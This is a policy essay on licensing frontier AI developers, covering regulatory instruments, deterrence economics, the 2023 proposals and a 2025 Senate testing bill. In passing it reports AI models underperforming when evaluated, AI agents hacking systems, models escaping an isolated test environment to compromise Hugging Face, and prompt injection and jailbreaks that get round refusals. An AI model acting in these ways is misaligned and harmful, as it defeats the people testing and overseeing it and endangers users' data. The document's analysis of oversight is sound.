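# Licensing Frontier AI and the Problem of Relying on Developers to Comply

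## What a license would do and why regulators depend on developers

Licensing frontier AI would require a company to get government permission before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. The government could refuse a license, attach conditions to it, or take it away. Lawmakers, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have argued for such schemes since 2023. Most of the rules governments have adopted so far are weaker. They require developers to assess their own models and report the results to an agency that has few ways to check whether the reports are complete.

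A frontier model is a general-purpose model that ranks among the most capable of its time and can write text, program and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how companies build one. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This produces the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model for particular uses, testing as it goes. The company then releases the model, either through a website or programming interface that it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about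 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so few companies can afford to try. Laws usually identify these models by a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training (10^26, for example) above which the rules apply.

Companies also use their models before releasing them, and they never release some of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may give an internal system powers that no customer gets, such as launching training runs. A company may therefore use its most capable model for some time before anyone outside knows it exists.

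### Instruments from the weakest to the strongest

Governments can oversee a developer in several ways without requiring a license. These differ in who supplies the facts, who can check them, and who has the power to stop a model.

| Instrument | Who supplies the information | Who can check it | What happens when it is missing | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, if it chooses | Nobody with legal power | Criticism, perhaps | The developer |
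| Registration | The developer, which files its details | The regulator, for the filing itself | A penalty, if the regulator knows the company should have filed | The developer |
| Reporting | The developer | The regulator, if it has other evidence | A penalty, if the regulator notices | The developer |
| Audit | An outside auditor, working from the developer's records and models | The auditor | An adverse finding | The developer, unless the law attaches a consequence to the finding |
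| Approval before release | The developer, through tests the regulator accepts | The regulator | No release | The regulator |
| Approval before training | The developer, through plans and forecasts | The regulator | No training run | The regulator |
| Power to suspend | Anyone with evidence of danger | The regulator | The model stays in use | The regulator, at any time |

Sixteen developers voluntarily committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Registration is useful even though it looks like mere paperwork by comparison. Kwon and Casper point out that an agency needs to know a company's training compute and capabilities to show that the law covers it, but often has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown this. A register solves that problem for companies,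 but the agency still does not learn which models they are running internally.

The large step in the table is from audit to approval, because approval makes the developer bear the consequences of missing evidence. A developer that fails to report a test result under a reporting rule faces no consequences until somebody notices, whereas under an approval rule it cannot release the model without that result. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval process modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. The process would apply to any model above a large compute threshold. Before training, the regulator would grant an authorization that fixes the timeline, the developer's estimates of how capabilities will progress, and the security measures. During training, which would be monitored, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment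 and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a card stating the conditions under which the company may deploy it.

There are two reasons to begin licensing before training, even though there is no model to test yet. First, a finished model can do harm before release, through theft of its weights or through internal use. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main challenges for its own scheme. Second, the decisions that matter most come early. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts thirty-three governance provisions by the stage they affect. Eleven apply to the early stages, when developers choose data and set the limits of a model's capabilities, and ten of those shape decisions.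 The other twenty-two apply later, and all of them require evidence, such as logs and incident reports. Regulators thus collect most of their evidence after developers have made the choices that are hardest to reverse.

The objection to requiring approval before training is that it relies on forecasts, and developers themselves find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do. That may be why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in the requirements. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval for particular runs. The decision could also be divided, as in nuclear law, where a reactor needs one permit for construction and another license for operation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses nuclear law as one of its regulatory models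 and considers separate approvals for training an AI model, releasing its weights and providing access through a programming interface.

The power to suspend is last in the table because it is the only instrument that applies to a model already in use. It also depends most on what the agency knows, since an agency that has not heard of a danger has no reason to use it.

### Licensing the developer, the model or the auditor

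A government could attach the license to the model. This suits testing, since there is a specific model to test, but the law then has to define which models need a license. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of the computing power; the model's performance on benchmarks; and its impact, such as how many commercial users it has. An outsider can estimate headcount or commercial use, but training compute and benchmark results for an unreleased model come mainly from the developer, so whether a model needs a license can depend on what the applicant discloses. Thresholds also become outdated. For example, developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when people use it, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

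*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the company instead of the model, because frontier AI changes too fast for any definition of a model to last, while a corporation stays recognizable. Regulating the company could cover all its models, including internal ones, as well as its research practices and security. That is a serious advantage because so much happens before release. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and withdrawing permission from an entire company is so drastic that an agency may never do it.

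The government could instead license private auditors, often called independent verification organizations, to assess developers. The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, takes this approach. An agency that cannot hire enough specialists may find it easier to supervise a few auditors than to examine models itself. But it then oversees developers indirectly, and the quality of its oversight depends on how much access the auditors get and who pays them.

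### How the information fails

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows things that the other needs and cannot observe. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Handing over the model would not close the gap, because a regulator with nobody who can test it would be hardly better off. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with parties who seek evidence from AI companies in disputes, lists seven things that the companies have and the other side lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs of use after release, the expertise, the computing power and the tools.

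Some writers see this dependence as a reason to rely on developers more. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that because regulators have limited expertise and information, developers should be responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators learn from them. This is sensible if developers are candid. The information they provide can fail to meet regulators' needs in four ways.

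The developer may not have measured the risk at all. *Certified Safe* gives the example of the American drug company S.E. Massengill, which in 1937 tested a liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance before selling it. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. AI developers test far more than that, but testing takes time, and a company that delays a release to do it may lose customers to a less careful rival. Even when developers do test, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly where testers had limited access or resources.

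A developer may have measured the risk and withheld the result. Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but they can also use those reasons to justify withholding an awkward finding. The legal power to demand documents helps a regulator only if the regulator knows what to ask for.

A developer may misstate what it found. Kwon and Casper observe that the California and New York statutes require summaries of the risks from internal use but not the underlying evaluation data, and that neither statute provides an independent way to verify the summaries. A developer can also report a false result in good faith, because in experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

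A developer may also report too late. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February and connects it to new tools. Each change looks immaterial by the company's own criteria, so none triggers a disclosure. The company could meet every deadline in the law even though, by March, its January assessment no longer describes the system.

The wording of a duty can make the first of these failures more likely. If a developer must act only once it "learns" of a danger, it has a reason not to test for one. For example, a hypothetical test might cost $2 million and have a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that the company would have to report, delaying its release at a cost of $100 million. Running the test would cost $12 million on average ($2 million plus a tenth of $100 million), while skipping it would cost nothing under the rule.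 A company might run the test anyway, for fear of lawsuits or of its own product, but much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and it is unclear how far the courts would make developers pay. A heavier penalty for concealing known dangers can even make matters worse, because it gives companies more reason to avoid learning of them.

Lawmakers can instead require specified tests by a fixed date, or hold the company responsible for what it should have known. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models partly does this by requiring a company to reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the company still judges whether it has such grounds.

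### When breaking the rule pays

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offense as a choice like any other: a person commits it if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offense, F the penalty and p the chance of conviction, the expected utility is

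pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For a company that cares only about average profit, this reduces to Y − pF. Write g for what the company gains by breaking the rule compared with obeying it. Breaking the rule does not pay only if

pF > g.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model on time without disclosing a problem that the law requires it to report. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, no probability of detection would deter it, because it would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If the penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the probability of detection is above 25 percent.

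This assumes that the company keeps its gain after being caught. If the government can confiscate the $50 million as well as collect the fine, the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)g, and the required chance of detection falls to 20 percent with the larger fine and to about 98 percent with the smaller. But a few months' lead over a competitor is hard to confiscate, so the simpler condition probably fits frontier AI better.

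A risk-neutral company responds only to the expected fine, which is the probability of being fined multiplied by the amount. A 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion therefore deters it as much as a 25 percent chance of losing $200 million. Becker concluded that, because detection costs money and a fine costs society almost nothing, the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to detect very few and fine them enormously. Legislatures seldom go that far. They cap fines, and no company can pay more than it owns. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, at least grows with the company. Licensing adds another penalty, since an agency that withdraws a license also takes away future revenue. For a company that depends on one or two leading models, this loss may be much larger than any fine.

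Becker also cites studies of seven felonies in the United States which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment did. It is an open question whether company boards respond the same way. Still, because F is capped, deterrence has to come mostly from the chance of detection.

Where does p come from? Let r be the chance that the company reports its own breach, and d the chance that somebody else uncovers a breach it has not reported. Then

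p = r + (1 − r)d.

The company chooses r. If it reports nothing, r is zero and p falls to d, the chance that the agency detects a violation on its own. With d at 5 percent, the $200 million penalty has an expected cost of $10 million against a gain of $50 million, and the legislature would have to raise the penalty above $1 billion to make not reporting unprofitable. If the company's reports are the only source of information, d is zero and no finite penalty is enough. A second penalty for failing to report does not solve the problem, since the agency has to discover that failure too.

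After release, d may be fairly high because users complain, researchers probe the model and competitors look for faults. Before release, it depends almost entirely on employees who are willing to speak up. A regulator can raise d by protecting those employees or by placing its own staff at the developer's offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the reactors it licenses and gives them live access to monitoring data.

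### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Companies sometimes report their own violations, and a government can give them an incentive to do so. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic model of enforcement and found two advantages. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect violators who report themselves, and those violators face a known sanction instead of an uncertain one.

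A company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of dF, where d is the chance of independent detection and F is the full penalty. If the law offers a reduced penalty R to those who report, a risk-neutral company will report whenever R is less than dF. With a 25 percent chance of detection and a full penalty of $200 million, it will report if R is below $50 million. Setting R just under $50 million barely weakens deterrence, because the violator pays nearly the same on average as before. A risk-averse company might accept slightly more than $50 million to avoid the uncertainty.

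Self-reporting requires a probability of detection, d, that does not depend on the company. If d is 5 percent, the reduced penalty must be below $10 million for the company to report. That is small compared with the $50 million gain, so the company would break the rule and then report itself. If d is zero, the company would report only if it faced no penalty or received a reward. Self-reporting lets an agency cover more with the investigators it has, but it cannot replace them.

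The model also applies to people who know what they have done. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to report, however large the discount. A regulator therefore needs to require developers to test, and needs some way of finding out whether they did.

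## The 2023 proposals to license frontier developers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea of licensing AI to the US Congress on May 16, 2023, when he testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. His own company would have needed a license. He said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported. Fortune (2025) says the agency he proposed would also audit models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

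Altman's spoken proposal left most of the design open. The "effort" to be licensed could be a company, a training run or a finished model. The requirement would depend on what a system can do. This is what matters for safety, but an agency would have to learn from the company what its unreleased models can do.

### Microsoft's two licenses

Nine days after Altman's call for licensing, Microsoft, which supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, set out much of the design. Its blueprint *Governing AI*, published on May 25, 2023, endorsed his call and proposed a new regulator with two kinds of license.

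One of the licenses Microsoft proposed would go to developers of "highly capable" models and cover both training and release. A company would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it, and pass several checkpoints. The regulator would then permit particular uses, and monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft wanted to start with a compute threshold, which it considered imperfect and unlikely to last, and soon replace it with one based on capabilities.

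The other license would go to the operators of the data centers where these models run. They would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, and possibly export control requirements. Microsoft modeled a further duty on the law that requires banks to know who their customers are and to watch for suspicious transactions. Data center operators would help confirm that developers held the right licenses, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

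This second license is the most useful part of the blueprint for a regulator that does not want to depend on developers. A company that trains a model in secret will not report itself, but whoever runs the data center can see how much computing power it is using. That raises the chance of independent detection, on which deterrence mostly depends. But the operator may not be independent of the developer. Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, so it would have been reporting on a close business partner. The blueprint would also let a developer run its own licensed data center, leaving no separate operator to report on it. An operator also cannot tell from the number of chips in use whether the resulting model is dangerous.

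### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, and they did not necessarily endorse every claim. They were concerned with general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They did not think any model of the time could do this, but thought the next generation might. Their case for regulation rests on three problems.

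The first problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone expecting or noticing them. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. Even without them, dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed, because a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Capabilities also grow after release. Users found that they could improve a model's answers by asking it to reason step by step, and a model with access to a search engine or a calculator can do things it could not do alone.

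Second, a developer that knows about a dangerous capability still cannot reliably stop people from using it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text such as an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may follow them and send out its user's private data. Often the harm depends on circumstances the developer cannot see, such as whether the model's copywriting is for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

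The third problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one or two years, and thieves could take a model before its release. A regulator cannot recall a copy once criminals or hostile governments have it.

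Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or infrastructure, will miss some of the worst risks, and that governments need to intervene during development, at release and afterwards. This argument supports controls before training better for security than for capabilities, because a regulator can check in advance how well a developer protects its weights but not what a model will be able to do. The spread of models also weakens the case for licensing somewhat. If rivals catch up within two years, refusing one company a license only delays the risks, unless the rivals need licenses too. The delay may still be useful if others use it to prepare, for instance by getting companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend.

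### Standards, visibility and compliance

The proposed regulatory system has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives, because in 2023 standards for the most advanced models barely existed. The second would show regulators what developers are doing, through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to get developers to comply, which could be voluntary certification, fines from a supervisory authority, or licenses.

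Their most specific standard ties release to assessed risk. A developer could release a model without special restrictions if it was extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even allowing for later improvements. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would restrict access to the weights and watch the model closely for perhaps 12 months. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, it would add safeguards, such as checking users' identities or limiting fine-tuning. If the risks were severe and the developer could not confidently reduce them, it would keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

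Under a licensing system, a company would need permission to release a frontier model widely and would have to comply with the standards to keep it. A second license might cover development, because companies use models internally before release. To get it, a company might have to show that it has adequate security, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses risks before each training run. It can supply this evidence before the model exists. The paper compares the idea to the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

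Anderljung and colleagues do not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They consider licenses justified only for the highest-risk activities, when evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and weaker measures look inadequate. They warn that a government acting too early could lock in bad rules and burden safety research. They also acknowledge that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses, and that a government could abuse its control over the technology. They were not satisfied with any of the legal definitions of a frontier model they considered, and they disagreed among themselves about which approach to take.

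The condition that there be evidence of danger is hard to meet because developers hold most of that evidence. A government that waits for it is relying on developers to show that they need to be licensed. Compulsory reporting and audits therefore have to be in place and working before anyone can tell whether licensing is justified.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee, announced a legislative framework on September 8, 2023. In the version from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.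 The body could audit applicants and would run a public database where researchers and consumers could look up models and serious incidents.

The Hawley-Blumenthal framework reached further than the other proposals because it covered systems such as facial recognition, which can endanger civil rights without being near the frontier. It was also vaguer, as the text does not specify whether a company needs the license before training or only before release. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which supports the proposal, treats it as a license to develop. Because the conditions concern a company's programs and set no level of danger at which the oversight body must refuse, a company could run an excellent testing program, discover a dangerous capability and still qualify. The framework's best feature is the audit power, which would let the body check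 an applicant's claims before granting a license.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Bills that would require federal approval came later.

### Objections and replies

A licensing system that leading companies ask for may protect them from competition. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, since a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. They reply that a compute threshold would exempt most small companies, that any company able to afford that much computing power can probably afford to comply, and that governments could subsidize smaller applicants. This is convincing about cost, because a few million dollars for testing is small compared with the cost of training a leading model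 and will not decide who competes. Delay could matter more, because an agency that took a year to approve a newcomer would give the established companies a year's lead.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer. Microsoft, which would have sold space in licensed data centers, offered to help governments decide who needed a license and what the license required. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that agencies use independent experts, rotate their staff and make officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules address officials who hope for a job in the industry, but they do less about honest officials who accept the industry's view because they have no other source of information.

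Developers who publish their weights could not meet some of the proposed conditions, because they cannot withdraw a model, monitor its use or check who uses it. Microsoft's requirement that powerful models run in licensed data centers would apparently rule out open release. Anderljung and colleagues consider open release a public good in general, partly because it lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. Such studies give regulators evidence that does not come from the developer. For the most capable models, however, Anderljung and colleagues would delay open release until the developer can show that it is safe, much as security researchers hold back news of a software flaw until the company has fixed it.

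Under their release standard, an open developer could still qualify by showing that its model poses no severe risk even after other people have modified it. That is a harder test than closed developers face, but it seems fair, since nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are public. Their treatment of smaller models is more troublesome. Because somebody could train an open model from just below the compute threshold to above it, they consider minimum requirements for open models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of that compute. This would cover many of the developers the threshold was meant to exempt.

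The threshold may miss dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow systems, which they would leave to more targeted rules, although they cite a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The threshold may also miss general-purpose models, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 10^25 two years later, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

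The paper proposes a threshold that falls over time according to a formula. But even a fixed threshold covers more models every year, as companies spend more on training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identified no model above 10^26 operations as of February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median estimate of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would therefore roughly double the regulator's work, while raising it to keep the number manageable would let more efficient models through.

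Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter, which tells the regulator where to look and not whether a model is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what governments can measure. The first-filter defense is a good reply to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because the regulator can examine and clear them. But the regulator may never hear about dangerous models below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that these rules assume someone can reliably measure or report training compute, an assumption it considers problematic.

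Governments may also lack the people to judge an application. Anderljung and colleagues agree, and want governments to invest in hiring because an agency without expertise will enforce rules weakly and be easier to capture. But experts would also need good tests, and in 2023 the methods for finding dangerous capabilities were mostly improvised. Without good tests, an agency could accept whatever tests the applicant had run, or refuse a license without being able to give a good reason. The situation has since improved. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study that covers events through June 2026, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading companies to evaluate models before release. Those evaluations depend on the companies' consent, which would not be needed if a license were required.

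Some critics doubt that licensing can work in a single country. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating how people use AI domestically is feasible, but argues that the worldwide development of frontier systems presents a verification problem unlike those of earlier technologies with military uses. Oversight of chips offers a partial answer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving the latest chips only to developers who take part in the regulatory scheme. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can track companies through the chips and energy that large training runs use, though this becomes less informative if progress stops depending on larger runs.

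Anderljung and colleagues have a different answer to the worry that companies will move abroad. A country could apply its rules to any model that people there can use, and few companies would give up a large market to avoid the rules. This should work for commercial products, but the threat of losing a market wouldn't deter a company that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally.

### Licensing the company instead of the model

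Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. This would cover internal models and remove much of the difficulty with thresholds. For example, if the law applied to every company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research, a company could not avoid regulation by training a model just below a compute limit. The government could also check spending more easily than training compute, since companies already report their spending to auditors and tax authorities.

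The approach would miss a small company that found a much more efficient method, or adapted somebody else's open model, until it grew large enough to count. How much this matters depends on whether frontier AI remains expensive. Anderljung and colleagues consider the possibility that millions of people could one day afford to build such models. Regulators could not then identify the right targets by company size or computing power, and they suggest that governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defenses.

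A law could use company size, the more reliable trigger, to decide who needs a license, and still require approval for each major model, since even a well-run company can build a dangerous one.

### How the companies' positions changed

The companies did not agree about licensing even in 2023. The Northlines reported that Microsoft repeated its proposal that year in a paper for India, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. Google instead asked governments to direct "sectoral regulators" to update their existing rules for AI, in a May 2023 policy paper that Microsoft's blueprint quotes. Under that approach, a banking regulator would oversee AI in banks, and nobody would license the underlying model.

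Altman and Smith testified at a Senate hearing in May 2025. According to Fortune, Altman told senators that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long." The magazine contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier, when he urged Congress to regulate and proposed the licensing agency.

Microsoft's later documents show a change in practice. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, assesses them more deeply when it finds such signs, and then applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. These steps resemble the conditions for a license in the 2023 blueprint, but Microsoft carries them out under its own procedure, without the regulator it once asked for. A company can follow an internal procedure and still favor licensing, so the framework is not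 a retraction of the 2023 proposal.

Anthropic, another leading developer, offered legislators a framework in 2025 that would require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares, and was surprised that it omits security measures such as protecting model weights. The omission is large compared with the 2023 proposals, in which the risk of theft was a main reason to license development. CSIS finds that companies generally prefer flexible frameworks that leave decisions to them.

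CSIS links the retreat from licensing to the federal government becoming more worried about overregulation than about safety. The burden of compliance probably played a part as well. In May 2023 nobody had written the conditions of a license, so a company could endorse the idea without knowing what it would have to do. When California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 with specific duties, including being able to shut a model down, industry opposition was significant, and the governor vetoed the bill.

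The companies' voluntary promises have not proved much more stable. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for federal rules, claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. It also argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A company can revise a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, but it would need the regulator's agreement to change the conditions of a license.

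## Bills that require federal approval before release

Two years after their 2023 framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a system would have to take part, and could not release the system otherwise. Unlike a licensing agency, the department would have no power to refuse permission. A developer that took part and supplied whatever the department requested could release its model, even if the model did badly in the tests.

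The department would have to set up the program within 90 days of enactment. The program would offer classified tests using attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, arrange outside assessments where feasible, and give each developer a report on the risks. The department could request a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about how the developer trained it. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

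The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test results to base regulation on. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evidence of danger before governments required licenses, which left governments waiting for developers to supply it. The best argument for the bill is that federal testing would let the government collect that evidence itself.

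Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* and said the country needed some way to track the national security risks. He and Blumenthal took a more urgent tone in September 2026, when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

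### One developer's path through the program

Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, plans to train a large model and sell access to it. Under the bill, a company becomes a developer when it takes steps to start a training run, so Alder's duties begin before the model exists. But Alder does not have to tell anyone how much computing power it uses. If it calculates that the run took 9 × 10^25 operations, it stays out of the program, and the department has to accept this figure unless somebody else, such as the data center's operator, reveals that the true figure was 1.1 × 10^26. The bill also does not explain how to count operations, so Alder could, for example, leave out the computing power it used to generate artificial training data and argue that it had followed the law.

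The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The department therefore could not lower the threshold by itself when developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

Even if Alder does come forward, it has to supply information only "on request," and the bill doesn't separately require it to report test results or accidents. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control and attempts by a system to deceive its operators, but it uses the term to describe what federal testers should study. If Alder's staff discovered that the model could help someone design a pathogen, the company could say nothing until somebody asked. The department could address this with a standing request for all safety tests and incidents, which the bill's wording seems broad enough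 to allow, but it would still have to trust Alder to answer completely.

The weights are much more useful, because officials can use them to run and test the model themselves. But Alder may have dozens of versions, and the department relies on the company to hand over the one it intends to sell. After the release, officials could compare the public model's answers with those of their own copy. The training data would be harder to check. Nobody is likely to notice a missing batch among trillions of examples, and retraining the model to see whether the result matched would cost too much.

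The testers also need to know how to get the best performance out of the model. Alder's engineers have worked with it for months. If they know of a setup that makes the model much better at breaking into computers, a federal team with a few weeks may not find that setup. If it doesn't, it would conclude that the model is safer than it is.

Suppose the department tests the model and its report warns of a severe risk. Alder can still release the model the next day. The program is supposed to recommend ways to contain or reduce the risks, but Alder does not have to adopt them. If Alder claims to have fixed the problem, the department can ask for the new weights and test again, but Alder does not have to wait for the result.

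Alder might not even have to wait for the first test result before release, since the bill sets no testing deadline or waiting period. But an ambitious Energy Secretary could argue that a company has not "participated" until its tests are complete. The bill does not define the word, so the courts would probably have to decide. The ban on release also has no separate starting date, so, read literally, it could stop every release for up to 90 days before there is a program to join.

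Internal use is the largest gap. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop Alder from using the model internally. If Alder never intended to sell the model, it could also argue that the model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that the law did not apply at all. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the sponsors' own example, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during testing and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. Federal testers might have recognized the danger earlier if they had already asked for the weights.

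The fine is better designed than the ban. In the earlier example, a company gained $50 million by breaking the rules. If it hid the violation for a year, it would owe at least $365 million when caught, so any chance of detection above about 14 percent would deter it. Because the fine grows every day, a violation becomes more expensive the longer the company hides it. But releasing a model that failed its tests is not a violation, so the company would owe nothing for doing so.

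The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. LegisLetter (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists the referral as the bill's latest action, and the sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later. The program could also become law as part of a larger bill. A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, combines measures on children's online safety with a title on AI risk that has the same section headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal program.

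### Access and approval

If a government only has access to a model before release, it can examine the model, but the developer decides whether to release it. If the law requires approval, the developer has to wait until the government agrees. A law can also take a middle course and let the developer release the model unless the government blocks it in time.

Approval rules and access rules differ most clearly when the agency is slow. Suppose developers submit 40 models in a year and the agency can test 25. The other 15 would reach the public untested under an access rule but would wait under an approval rule, which gives their developers a reason to send complete evidence and to want the agency to hire more people. An access rule with a fixed waiting period instead gives developers a reason to send disorganized files on the last permitted day.

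Besides creating a queue, an approval requirement may lead officials to ask for more tests than they need, because they would probably get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a harmless one. Both problems are good reasons to limit the requirement to the models most likely to be dangerous.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024 takes roughly this approach, with permit requirements that depend on a model's level of concern. Regulators could stop a release by refusing a permit, which they could not do under the Hawley-Blumenthal program. But the requirements depend heavily on the first classification, so a company that understates what its model can do may face lighter requirements and less of the testing that would expose the mistake. The Center wrote the bill as a model for legislators, so it had no formal status in Congress.

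The same distinction applies to the framework Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed in October 2026. Federal testing can stop a release only if the law requires a satisfactory result first or gives an official the power to block the release.

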